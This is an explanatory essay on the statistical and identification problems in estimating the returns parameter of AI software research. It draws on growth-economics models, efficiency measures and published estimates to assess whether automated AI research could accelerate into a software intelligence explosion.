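# Identification and Statistical Problems in Estimating the Returns to AI Research

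## The returns parameter and how it is read from historical data

AI systems improve when developers train them with more computing power ("compute") and when developers find algorithms, data and training methods that get better results from the same compute. The second kind of improvement, called software progress, comes from research. The returns parameter, r, measures how much software progress an increase in research effort eventually produces. If doubling research effort doubles the efficiency of AI software, r is 1. If it quadruples efficiency, r is 2, because efficiency has doubled twice.

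The value of r matters because AI systems have begun to do AI research themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, where the share of approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. If AI systems took over the whole research process, better software would supply more or better automated researchers, who would improve the software again. This loop could accelerate without any new hardware, which is often called a software intelligence explosion, or it could slow down as further improvements became harder to find. In the standard model, which of these happens depends on whether r is above or below 1.

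Nobody can observe r directly. Researchers infer it from records of past software progress and past research effort.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance, so A doubles when the compute needed halves. Similarly, a car that uses 5 litres of petrol to cover 100 kilometres is twice as fuel-efficient as one that uses 10.

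*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, the amount of training needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700. On this measure, A rose 700-fold in seven years, which is about nine and a half doublings, or growth by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year.

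### The law of motion

The model that links efficiency to research comes from growth economics. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe how research raises the productivity of a whole economy, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software. It consists of one equation, the law of motion:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of efficiency. On the right, I is research input, which analysts measure by the number of researchers or papers, spending, compute or some mixture of these. The constant θ accounts for the units and does not affect r, which depends on the two exponents.

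The duplication parameter λ determines how much a rise in research input I speeds up progress at a given moment. Doubling I multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^λ. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.41 times as fast, because some of them pursue the same ideas or wait for one another's results.

The fishing-out parameter β measures how much past gains slow further ones. If research input stays the same, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. When β is 1, a field that has doubled its efficiency improves at half its former percentage rate unless it adds researchers. When β is 0, past gains do not affect the growth rate, so a constant research staff sustains constant percentage growth. A negative β would mean that each discovery makes the next one easier, and progress would accelerate even with a fixed human workforce.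 Cunningham and colleagues note that historical studies of software do not find this. Some papers write φ for 1 − β, which turns the law into dA/dt = θ · A^φ · I^λ.

The returns parameter is the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β. Suppose two fields have constant research staffs and are identical except that the second's staff is twice as large. The second field at first progresses 2^λ times as fast, but it also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which limits its lead. Solving the law of motion shows that, once the starting level has become negligible, A^β is proportional to I^λ times the time elapsed. In the long run, the second field's efficiency therefore settles at 2^(λ/β) times the first's, a lead of r doublings.

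### Reading r from two growth rates

The simplest way to estimate r needs no separate values for λ and β. It assumes balanced growth, a state in which efficiency and research input both grow at constant rates, g_A and g_I. Taking logarithms of the law of motion gives

ln g_A = ln θ − β · ln A + λ · ln I

On balanced growth the left-hand side never changes, so the changes on the right must cancel. Each year ln A rises by g_A and ln I rises by g_I. Hence

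λ · g_I = β · g_A, and so r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

Growth in research input speeds up progress, while fishing-out, the tendency for new ideas to become harder to find, slows it. The rate of progress is constant only when these effects balance. In that case, the ratio estimator calculates r by dividing the rate of progress by the growth rate of research input.

Suppose efficiency doubles every year while research input doubles every two years. Over a decade, efficiency doubles ten times and input doubles five times, so r is 10/5, or 2. Dividing the yearly growth rates in log points, 0.69 and 0.35, gives the same answer. Dividing the ordinary percentage growth rates, 100% and about 41%, gives 2.4 instead. The discrepancy is small at the few percent a year typical of whole economies, but AI inputs and outputs grow far faster, so growth by a factor of 3 a year is entered as ln 3, about 1.10.

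The method is appealing because it needs only two growth rates, whose ratio gives an estimate of r. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort each tripled yearly, which makes r exactly 1. Erdil and colleagues recommend the ratio only for rough estimates, since it can be badly misleading when growth is unsteady.

### Why the threshold is 1

In the historical record research input comes mostly from people, and companies decide how many to hire. Full automation changes this, because the supply of research labour then depends on the software. The usual assumption is that automated research labour grows in proportion to efficiency: I = kA, where the constant k reflects a fixed stock of hardware. Putting this into the law of motion gives

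(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

The path of growth now depends on the sign of λ − β. If λ is larger than β, so that r exceeds 1, the growth rate rises as A rises and progress accelerates. If the two are equal, growth continues at a constant rate. If λ is smaller, growth slows. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* borrows the labels "foom" and "fizzle" for acceleration and slowdown. In a fizzle, efficiency keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before, by about 15% when λ is 0.8 and β is 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the threshold for acceleration as φ + λ > 1 for the case in which research labour substitutes readily for compute. This is equivalent to λ > β, with φ = 1 − β.

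Taken literally, the model implies that A becomes infinite in finite time when r is above 1. No real technology can do that. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually as software runs into computational and physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

The parameter r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how sharply. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three areas of AI research and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If λ were instead 0.40 and β 0.29, r would barely change, but a tenfold speed-up would take about 30 doublings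 instead of 8.5.

The safety of the proportionality assumption depends on what A measures. If A measures how efficiently a finished AI system uses compute when it runs, the assumption follows almost from arithmetic, because halving the compute per system lets the same data centre run twice as many automated researchers. However, existing estimates of r for AI research mostly rest on training efficiency. More efficient training produces more capable researchers, so these estimates need a further assumption that capability converts one for one into an effective number of researchers. Chan and colleagues make that assumption and call it potentially questionable.

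The threshold for r depends on how strongly the automated workforce scales with efficiency, A. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, write this workforce as proportional to A^c, where c is a constant. Substituting I = kA^c into the law of motion shows that progress accelerates when r exceeds 1/c. If doubling efficiency raised effective research labour by only 41%, c would be 0.5 and r would have to exceed 2. If gains in capability were worth more than gains in headcount, c could be larger than 1, which would put the threshold below 1.

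Partial automation also weakens the link. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks. They calculate that if r is 1, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by 15% for acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that the actual effect since early 2025 is 9% per point, based on a survey of Anthropic engineers that they think very likely overstates the benefit. With a 9% effect, r would have to be about 1.7 for the loop to accelerate at that degree of automation. They also expect the effect per point to be rising, which would lower the required r.

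### How close the estimates lie to 1

Published central estimates of r for software range from about 0.8 for a chess engine to about 4 for programs that solve logic problems, and most of the intervals around them include 1. Modest errors can therefore move an estimate from one side of 1 to the other. For example, an analyst who estimates r at 1.2 and then learns that research input grew a third faster than recorded has to lower the estimate to 0.9.

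Errors in measured progress can be larger than that. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that software progress cuts the compute requirement tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. With research input tripling every year, the ends of that interval correspond to r values of about 0.6 and 3.6.

### Too little data, or the wrong kind

A wide interval around r may be a statistical problem, meaning that the data are of the right kind but too few or too noisy. The law of motion has three unknowns (θ, λ and β), so solving for them takes at least three periods in which both efficiency growth and research input are known. Erdil and colleagues put the minimum at four once the model includes even a simple noise term, and a tight estimate takes many more. In several AI fields, the only figure available is one average growth rate over a number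 of years. More observations would narrow the interval, but until they are available, estimates must also rely on prior assumptions.

An identification problem is one that more data of the same kind cannot solve. In the earlier example, efficiency doubles every year and research input doubles every two years. If both grow perfectly smoothly, a λ of 1 with a β of 0.5 fits the history exactly, and so does a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.25. Even a century of such data, free of measurement error, would give an analyst no grounds for choosing between the two pairs.

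Both pairs give an r of 2. A third possibility is that λ and β are both 0, so efficiency doubles every year regardless of research input, which happens to grow over the same years. This also fits the record perfectly, and the ratio estimator still returns 2, even though extra research would have no effect on efficiency. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst needs a different kind of evidence, such as periods in which research input surged or stalled for reasons unrelated to progress in the field.

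Estimating r from historical data raises both identification and statistical problems. The value of g_A depends on which measure of efficiency the analyst chooses. The measure of research input may miss relevant work. Ho and Whitfill point out that counting only the staff and compute of AI companies leaves out academic research, which probably grows more slowly, so the estimate of r comes out too low. The series are short and noisy. Research also takes time to pay off, and growth may be too unsteady for the ratio to hold. Promising fields attract money and people, so progress raises research input as well as resulting from it. Compute also grew rapidly throughout the period, and some gains that analysts credit to research may have depended on it, which would make r look too high. A longer record of the same kind would reduce the noise, but it would not separate cause from effect or the contribution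 of research from that of compute.

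## Methods borrowed from the economics of ideas, and where they fit AI badly

Economists developed the law of motion and the ratio estimator to explain why rich economies have not grown faster despite employing more researchers. They used national statistics that span decades and change by a few percent a year. Records of AI research cover only a few years and a few companies, and the quantities they track often double or triple within a year.

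### From Romer's model to Jones's

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a model in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to the amount of research it does, so doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. Erdil and colleagues note that this is a special case of the law of motion, with λ = 1 and β = 0.

Jones objected in 1995 that this does not match history. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* recounts that populations grew greatly over the last century and the proportion of people doing research grew even faster, yet economic growth did not speed up. Jones instead made β positive, so that the long-run growth rate equals r times the growth rate of research input. If research input grows by 4% a year and r is 0.4, productivity grows by 1.6% a year.

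Other economists explained the same facts by the growing number of products. As an economy makes more kinds of products, it spreads its researchers across them, so the research effort per product may not grow. Research would then look less productive in national totals even if each product were as easy to improve as before. Studies of single technologies can test this explanation.

### How Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity

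In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) define research productivity as the output of research divided by the number of researchers. They measure it for the whole US economy and for individual industries, products and firms.

They measure output as a proportional growth rate. For the economy, this is growth in total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital. For computer chips, it is growth in transistor density.

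Research input was harder to match to each case. For example, good data exist on the falling price of light, but electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to it. In a passage that Erdil and colleagues quote, Bloom and colleagues explain that they left this case out because they did not know how to construct a research series covering all of that work. They published the cases they were most confident in.

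Where suitable records of research spending were available, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" divided that spending by researchers' wages to get a number of "effective researchers". A country that spends $100 billion a year on research when a researcher costs $100,000 a year has one million effective researchers. If spending and wages both double, the number stays at one million. The spending includes equipment, but the calculation treats a dollar spent on equipment as equivalent to a dollar of researchers' time.

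The last step is to assume that λ is 1. The law of motion then gives

research productivity = g_A / I = θ · A^(−β)

Each 1% rise in A therefore lowers research productivity by about β%, which means that

β = (yearly decline in research productivity) / g_A

For the whole economy, the decline was about 5% a year, according to the summary in *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025). With total factor productivity growing at about 1.6% a year, β is 3.1 and r is 0.32.

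Moore's law, the observation that chip density doubles about every two years, gives a very different r. Bloom and colleagues find that sustaining this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase over about 43 years is growth of 6.7% a year in log points. Density grew by about 35% a year, so β is roughly 0.19 and r is roughly 5.

Research productivity thus fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, yet the returns parameter for chips is about 16 times as high. Ideas get harder to find whenever β is above 0, but automated research still accelerates as long as β is below λ. Evidence that AI researchers must work harder for each gain therefore does not rule out an intelligence explosion.

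Assuming that λ is 1 has little effect on the estimate of r when growth is steady. If λ were really 0.5 for chips, β would also halve and r would stay at 5. The choice of λ matters somewhat more when growth changes pace. Suppose research input grows by 4% a year and productivity by 1.6%, and the productivity growth rate falls by 1% of its value each year. Then r is 0.32 if λ is 1 and 0.27 if λ is 0.5. Erdil and colleagues later re-estimated the law on US productivity data without fixing λ in advance.

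Boeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same method outside the United States and reached a similar main finding, according to the blog Nintil.

### What other economists dispute

One dispute is over whether research output should be measured as proportional growth. A commentator in *Should-Read*, a series from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, accepted that ideas are becoming harder to find by this measure but doubted that it should be the benchmark. For US patents, the choice of measure reverses the trend. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, report that new patent applications per researcher rose by 1.1% a year between 1968 and 2019. When they divided new applications by the stock of patents in force before calculating the amount per researcher, the result fell by 1.3% a year.

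Erdil and colleagues' rule is to choose an A that eventually grows exponentially when research input does. Another reason to count proportional gains in automated AI research is that the standard model assumes doubling efficiency doubles the research workforce, whatever the starting level. The benchmark objection is therefore weaker here than in the debate about the economy.

Growiec and colleagues also criticise the input measure for not treating research capital, such as laboratories and computers, as a separate input. They built a series for this capital by adding each year's investment and writing off 15% of the existing stock. They then estimated how readily capital and labour can replace each other in producing patent applications, and found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8. A value below 1 means that a shortage of either input holds back research even when the other is plentiful.

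They estimate that capital was the scarce input. Once they allowed for it, the combined productivity of labour and capital fluctuated around a constant level instead of falling. They conclude that finding ideas requires better equipment, and that ideas have not become harder to find. A calculation that leaves out capital would attribute the effect of the capital shortage to fishing-out, so its estimate of β would be too high and its estimate of r too low.

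Growiec and colleagues' result depends partly on their output measure, since patent applications per researcher were already rising before they added capital to the analysis. They acknowledge that firms may have become more willing to patent, or that the average patent may have become less valuable. However, repeating the analysis with quality-adjusted productivity and with breakthrough patents largely confirmed their results. In AI, the closest counterpart to a laboratory is experimental compute, and the elasticity between compute and labour needs its own estimate.

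Ando and colleagues challenge the finding of declining productivity more directly. Using US Census data on manufacturing firms from 1976 to 2018, they find that the marginal return on firms' R&D has doubled since the 1970s. They also ask why companies would keep raising R&D budgets if their research productivity were falling by 8 to 10% a year, as Bloom and colleagues' figures for private firms imply.

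The two sets of results are compatible, because Ando and colleagues measure the effect of research on a firm's own revenue. When a firm's new product replaces a rival's, the firm gains all of the rival's sales, even if the product is only slightly better. Ando and colleagues conclude that innovations now make competitors' technology obsolete faster. A firm can therefore earn more from research while the economy gets less lasting growth from each researcher. Rising budgets are also inconclusive, because in Jones's model steady growth requires research to keep expanding.

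### Inputs that multiply every year

Economists usually estimate λ and β from data in which the research workforce grows slowly. Growiec and colleagues put the growth of US research labour at 2.1% a year. Ho and Whitfill put OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025 at 0.85 log points a year for staff and 1.3 for spending on compute, or factors of about 2.3 and 3.7 a year. OpenAI's staff therefore grew proportionally about as much in one year as the US research workforce does in four decades.

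Full automation would take the law much further outside its tested range. Chan and colleagues calculate that a fully automated research workforce would grow 100-fold over months or years, even at the current pace of efficiency improvements. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

The law of motion treats λ as a constant, so analysts apply the same exponent to a 2% increase and to a 100-fold one. A 100-fold increase makes progress 100 times as fast at that moment if λ is 1, but only 6.3 times as fast if λ is 0.4. Analysts cannot use the ratio estimator to choose between these forecasts.

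It is also unclear whether λ would stay the same in a sudden expansion. Over seven decades, universities can train specialists, and organisations can open new lines of research and learn how to divide the work. A workforce that grows as much within a year has little time for this and may duplicate more work. But automated researchers can share code and results almost immediately, so they may need less time to organise. National data provide little evidence about either effect because they come from workforces that grew slowly.

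### Spending without a suitable price index

Dividing research spending by wages works well if wages are the main cost, or if equipment prices move in step with them. Neither condition holds in AI research. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute makes up 59 to 75% of research spending at frontier companies, and the price of a given amount of compute falls quickly while researchers' pay rises. No standard price index covers this mix of compute and labor.

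Suppose that in one year research spending triples, wages rise by 10% and the price of compute falls by 30%. Adjusting all spending for wage growth gives a 2.7-fold increase in research input. If two-thirds of the spending goes to compute, adjusting instead with a price index weighted by spending shares gives a 3.7-fold increase. If efficiency also triples that year, r is 1.10 by the wage-based method and 0.84 by the weighted one. The wage-based method tends to make r too high when compute is getting cheaper. Even the weighted figure is approximate, because the correct weights depend on how easily compute can replace researchers.

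Wages can also bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Erdil and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu's (2023) argument that the marginal researcher may be less productive than the average one. If a company hires so fast that its newest staff contribute less than the existing team, the wage calculation overstates the growth of its effective research input, and the estimate of r is too low.

AI systems that do research add another cost. The compute they run on is payment for labour, whereas the compute companies use to test ideas is closer to laboratory equipment. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. They cite figures from Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.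 Headcounts exclude this labour. Total spending includes it, but converting that total into research effort requires separate prices for the three components.

### A few companies instead of a national series

The Census surveys that Ando and colleagues use cover roughly 40,000 businesses a year, so one firm's hiring freeze hardly affects the totals. In a series for a single AI company, a hiring freeze could change the growth rate of research input for a whole year. Moving staff from research to product development could also change it, even if the published headcount stayed the same.

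A large sample also helps economists look for causes. Ando and colleagues, for instance, supplement their basic estimates with instruments, which isolate changes in R&D that the firm's own success did not cause. There are only a handful of AI companies, and they all respond to similar news at the same time, so economists have far fewer such changes to compare.

A company's records also omit relevant research done elsewhere. Bloom and colleagues dropped the price of light from their study for this reason. They could study only technologies with well-matched records because they were asking about research in general. Someone estimating r for frontier AI can use a better-documented technology instead only by assuming that the two have similar returns.

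Financial results can't replace research records, because an AI company's revenue may rise when its model displaces a competitor's, a pattern Ando and colleagues describe in manufacturing. An estimate of r based on revenue would count customers won from other companies as software progress.

### Unlimited researchers and Trammell's ceiling

The law of motion sets no upper limit on the speed of progress. If A stays fixed, a large enough increase in I can produce any growth rate, as long as λ is above 0. Duplication of effort does raise the number of researchers needed. With a λ of 0.4, for example, progress becomes ten times as fast with about 316 times as many researchers, and 1,000 times as fast with about 32 million times as many.

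This is implausible, as Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* with the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, and probably repeat this several times. Extra engineers could divide some of the work, but they could not start the later steps until the earlier ones had finished.

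AI research has similar limits. Some computations in a training run depend on the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes other advances, such as faster chips. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more, although developers can improve an existing model repeatedly between runs. Researchers must also avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine their findings.

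Trammell adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers work productively at once. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents is one of his examples. The effective research input is then limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together. In the notation of the law of motion, a simple version replaces I with the smaller of I and a ceiling P:

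(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ · A^(−β) · [min(I, P)]^λ

As long as I is below P, this is the original law. Above the ceiling, more researchers add nothing until P rises.

Better technology can raise the ceiling. Suppose P grows in proportion to A^p, where p is a constant, and automated research labour grows in proportion to A, as in the standard model. If p is at least 1, the ceiling rises at least as fast as research labour, and the usual threshold for r applies. If p is below 1, research labour eventually reaches the ceiling, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λp−β). Progress then accelerates only if p is greater than β/λ, or equivalently, r is greater than 1/p.

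If λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6, r is 1.5. Without a binding ceiling, each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate by 23%. With a p of 0.8, the increase is only 9%, so progress still accelerates, but more gradually. With a p of two-thirds, the growth rate stays constant. These outcomes correspond to the three cases that Trammell distinguishes. At lower values of p, progress slows even though r is well above 1.

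Another identification problem is that past growth rates provide little information about p. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that research inputs were the tighter constraint. If so, research inputs (I) were below the ceiling (P) throughout the historical record, and the data would look the same whatever the ceiling's height or growth rate.

Historical estimates of r can still count against an explosion. In Trammell's model, a fixed stock of hardware can support one only if r is above 1, meaning that algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown. But an r above 1 is no longer sufficient, because the outcome also depends on the ceiling.

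Ho and Whitfill describe an earlier version of Trammell's idea, in which the level of software quality determines how much research effort can be useful. The limit takes hold gradually, which is more realistic than a sudden cut-off but requires another parameter for its sharpness. They acknowledge that the change makes the model harder to estimate. An analyst who already struggles to separate λ from β would also need to estimate the limit's height, growth rate and sharpness.

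The switch from human to automated research could also raise the ceiling abruptly. New AI researchers can start with identical knowledge, without years of education, and share machine-readable results, so Trammell expects many more of them could work together productively. That would delay the point at which the ceiling binds, but would leave open how fast the ceiling rises afterwards. The ceiling restricts the gains from adding researchers, which is the main way automation speeds up research in most existing models. Automation could also speed up research by making each AI researcher more capable, or by making teams more varied in their approaches than today's near-identical copies.

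Trammell suggests measuring the missing parameter by experiment. Researchers could give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and compare the groups' progress over a fixed period. Researchers could then see at what group size additional agents mostly duplicate work, and how much that size rises with better coordination tools. The design would have to separate duplication from fishing-out, since a larger group that progresses faster also reaches the harder ideas sooner.

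## How the choice of progress measure changes the estimate

The ratio estimator's answer depends on what the analyst counts as progress, so an estimate of r can be interpreted only if the progress measure is specified. Suppose an image classifier's accuracy rises from 90% to 95% in a year, while research input grows by 0.86 log points, the yearly rate that Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses for staff at leading AI companies. Accuracy grew by 0.05 log points, so r is 0.06. But the error rate halved, so if progress means the inverse of the error rate, it grew by 0.69 log points and r is 0.81.

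### What happens when the unit changes

Suppose one analyst measures progress by A and another by B = A^k, where k is a positive constant. If k is 2, each doubling of A counts as two doublings of B. Since ln B = k · ln A,

g_B = k · g_A, and so g_B/g_I = k · (g_A/g_I)

The second analyst's r is k times the first's. This does not depend on balanced growth. Substituting A = B^(1/k) into the law of motion gives

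(1/B)(dB/dt) = k · θ · B^(−β/k) · I^λ

The exponent λ stays the same and β becomes β/k, so λ/β becomes kλ/β.

Changing the unit cannot change whether progress accelerates, so the threshold for r must change too. In the standard model, automated research labour is proportional to A, and therefore to B^(1/k). The growth rate of B is then proportional to B^((λ−β)/k), so progress accelerates when λ exceeds β, as before. In the second analyst's units, that condition is r > k. An analyst who switches from A to B but keeps the threshold at 1 implicitly assumes that research labour doubles whenever B doubles, rather than whenever A doubles.

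The same reasoning covers the more general case from Ho and Whitfill, in which research labour grows in proportion to A^c and the threshold is 1/c. When progress is measured by B, the threshold is k/c, which equals 1 only if k equals c, so that B is proportional to automated research labour. Any other measure of progress has to be converted into research labour, and an error in the conversion affects the conclusion as much as an error in r does.

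Cunningham and colleagues, for example, define capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Comparing models, they estimate that multiplying training compute by 2.72 (one log point) adds about 6.5 points to the index, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Capability is then proportional to A^6.5, so an r of 1 in efficiency becomes 6.5 in capability. Progress sustains its own acceleration only if research effort grows faster than capability to the power 1/6.5, or 0.15, which is why they require 15% more research productivity per index point. If Epoch AI rescaled the index so that each point became two, the 6.5 would become 13 and the 15% would become about 8%, but the conclusion would not change.

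Multiplying A by a constant leaves its growth rate unchanged, so the choice of base year has no effect on r, but adding or subtracting a constant changes the growth rate and can therefore change r. If an analyst used index points directly as A, a rise from 100 to 115 would be growth of 0.14 log points, and a further rise to 130 would be growth of 0.12. Subtracting 50 from every score would raise these figures to 0.26 and 0.21. The zero point of such an index is a convention, so any r calculated from its raw points depends on that convention.

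### Compute needed to reach a fixed score

The most direct measure of efficiency is the least compute needed to train a system to a fixed score on a benchmark, tracked over time. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured this in 2020 for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. They used the score of AlexNet, a system from 2012, as the target. By 2019, reaching that score took 44 times less compute than in 2012, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

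In 2022, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu instead estimated progress on ImageNet with a statistical model of many systems. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 9 months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. Efficiency therefore grew by 0.92 log points a year, compared with 0.52 for the 16-month halving time. If research input grew by 0.86 log points a year, r would be 1.07 with the 9-month estimate and 0.60 with the 16-month estimate.

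The choice between these two figures has a large effect on one published estimate, the central value of 1.2 that Tadepalli lists for Davidson and Houlden (2025). The reasoning behind it starts from an r of 1.4 for image recognition. Upward adjustments for the greater capability that efficient training buys, and for improvements made after the main training run, bring this to about 4. An allowance for slower growth in experimental compute lowers it to 3. The next step replaces the 9-month doubling time with the 16-month one:

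3 × 9/16 ≈ 1.7

The argument for this step is that researchers have repeatedly gained access to more hardware and found algorithms suited to it, which they could not keep doing in a software intelligence explosion because the hardware would be fixed. Holding the target at AlexNet's score leaves out more of the gains from those algorithms. A final deduction, for returns that worsen as software approaches its limits, brings the estimate to 1.2.

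The reason for preferring a fixed, low target is sound, but the size of the correction is doubtful. It is right only if hardware scale explains the whole gap between 9 and 16 months, and the two studies also differ in their data and methods. The interval around the 9-month figure includes 16 months, so the gap may just be estimation error.

Language models offer a better-documented case of a fixed target. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a set level of text-prediction error as fast as possible, and contestants publish the details of every record. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) uses these records and earlier replications of GPT-2 to estimate that efficiency improved 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026 with the training data held constant. Including gains from better data and better use of data raises the estimate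 to about 2.2-fold a year. With research input growing at 0.86, r is 0.55 at the first rate and 0.92 at the second.

The estimated contribution of data also depends on the benchmark. Gundlach compares the original GPT-2 with replications trained on a selection of educational web pages. The smallest replication matched the original's score on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, after training on about a tenth as much text. Gundlach warns that the educational pages may resemble HellaSwag more closely than the original data did. In that case, part of the tenfold gain would disappear on a different benchmark.

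Analysts must also decide which models' training compute to count. Developers can train a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of an earlier model, BERT, with about 3% of BERT's training compute. Efficiency rose about 33-fold if only DistilBERT's compute is counted. But training DistilBERT required BERT, and training both took about 103% of BERT's compute, so there was no gain if both are counted.

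Counting arithmetic operations instead of hours or dollars seems to make less difference, at least recently. Gundlach estimates that running the same operations faster contributed only a 1.1-fold gain to the speedrun between 2024 and 2026. For the largest version of GPT-2, the estimated gain between 2019 and 2024 is about 2.25-fold, but the prices and training details behind that estimate are so uncertain that the true gain could be negligible.

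### Fitting a model to many systems

For most of the history of language models, no one trained successive systems to exactly the same score. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) therefore fitted an equation to 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. It predicts a model's text-prediction error from its size, the amount of text it trained on and its date. When a later model does better than an earlier one with the same size and amount of data, the researchers attribute the difference to better algorithms. They then calculated that the compute needed to match an earlier model halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

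This is a 2.7-fold gain per year, which later work usually rounds to 3. With input growth of 0.86, the rounding alone raises r from 1.15 to 1.28.

A fitted model can use data from far more systems than a fixed target can, but it needs assumptions about how progress happens. Anson Ho's February 2026 review for Epoch AI acknowledges that one of Ho's own models assumes every company has equally good software at any given date, which is clearly false. According to the review, Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times lower, or substantially higher.

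Fitting a line to the few systems that reach a given score avoids such assumptions, but it can produce absurd rates of efficiency growth. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched its performance with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, efficiency would rise more than 200-million-fold in a year.

### Capability indices and time horizons

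A single benchmark stops being useful once most systems score near the top. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem with a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025). The method assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit all the scores together. It can place two models on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common, as long as scores from other models link their benchmarks.

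An analyst can use the index to measure software progress in two ways. One is the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed capability, which the main analysis estimates at 6-fold a year. Comparing individual models directly gives estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, though Ho and colleagues consider this method quite unreliable. The other measure is the rise in capability at fixed compute, which has a median of about 0.4 of the paper's capability units a year and a range of 0.1 to 1.6. An analyst has to convert this rise into an equivalent amount of compute before dividing it by the growth of research input and comparing the result with 1.

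Time horizons require a similar conversion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and records which tasks each AI system completes. From these results it estimates a system's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. In a January 2026 release, METR found that this horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is growth of 1.93 log points a year. Requiring an 80% success rate shortens the horizon but does not change the doubling time, so the choice of success rate does not affect r.

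Growth in training compute also lengthens time horizons. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the growth of the horizon as proportional to the combined growth of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency 3.5-fold, they grow by a combined 2.76 log points a year. On these figures, the horizon has grown roughly in line with the product of compute and efficiency raised to the power 0.70.

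An efficiency gain of 3.5-fold a year gives an r of 1.46 when input grows at 0.86. Under the rescaling result, measuring progress by the part of horizon growth due to software multiplies r by 0.70, which gives 1.02. If research labour grows in proportion to efficiency, the threshold also falls from 1 to 0.70, so each estimate is about 1.46 times its threshold. An analyst who used the horizon but kept the threshold at 1 would wrongly conclude that progress was close to slowing down.

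### How far apart the estimates of r are

Estimates differ widely even among measures of training efficiency. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and found much larger gains at high compute than at low. Cunningham and colleagues summarise these results as gains of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. The table divides these and three other published rates by the same growth in research input, 0.86 log points a year.

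| Yearly gain | What it measures | Source | Log points a year | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Pretraining, small scale | Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 2.5× | Pretraining, frontier scale | Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| 3× | Pretraining | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| 3.5× | All training | Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 1.25 | 1.46 |
| 10× | All training | Epoch AI | 2.30 | 2.68 |

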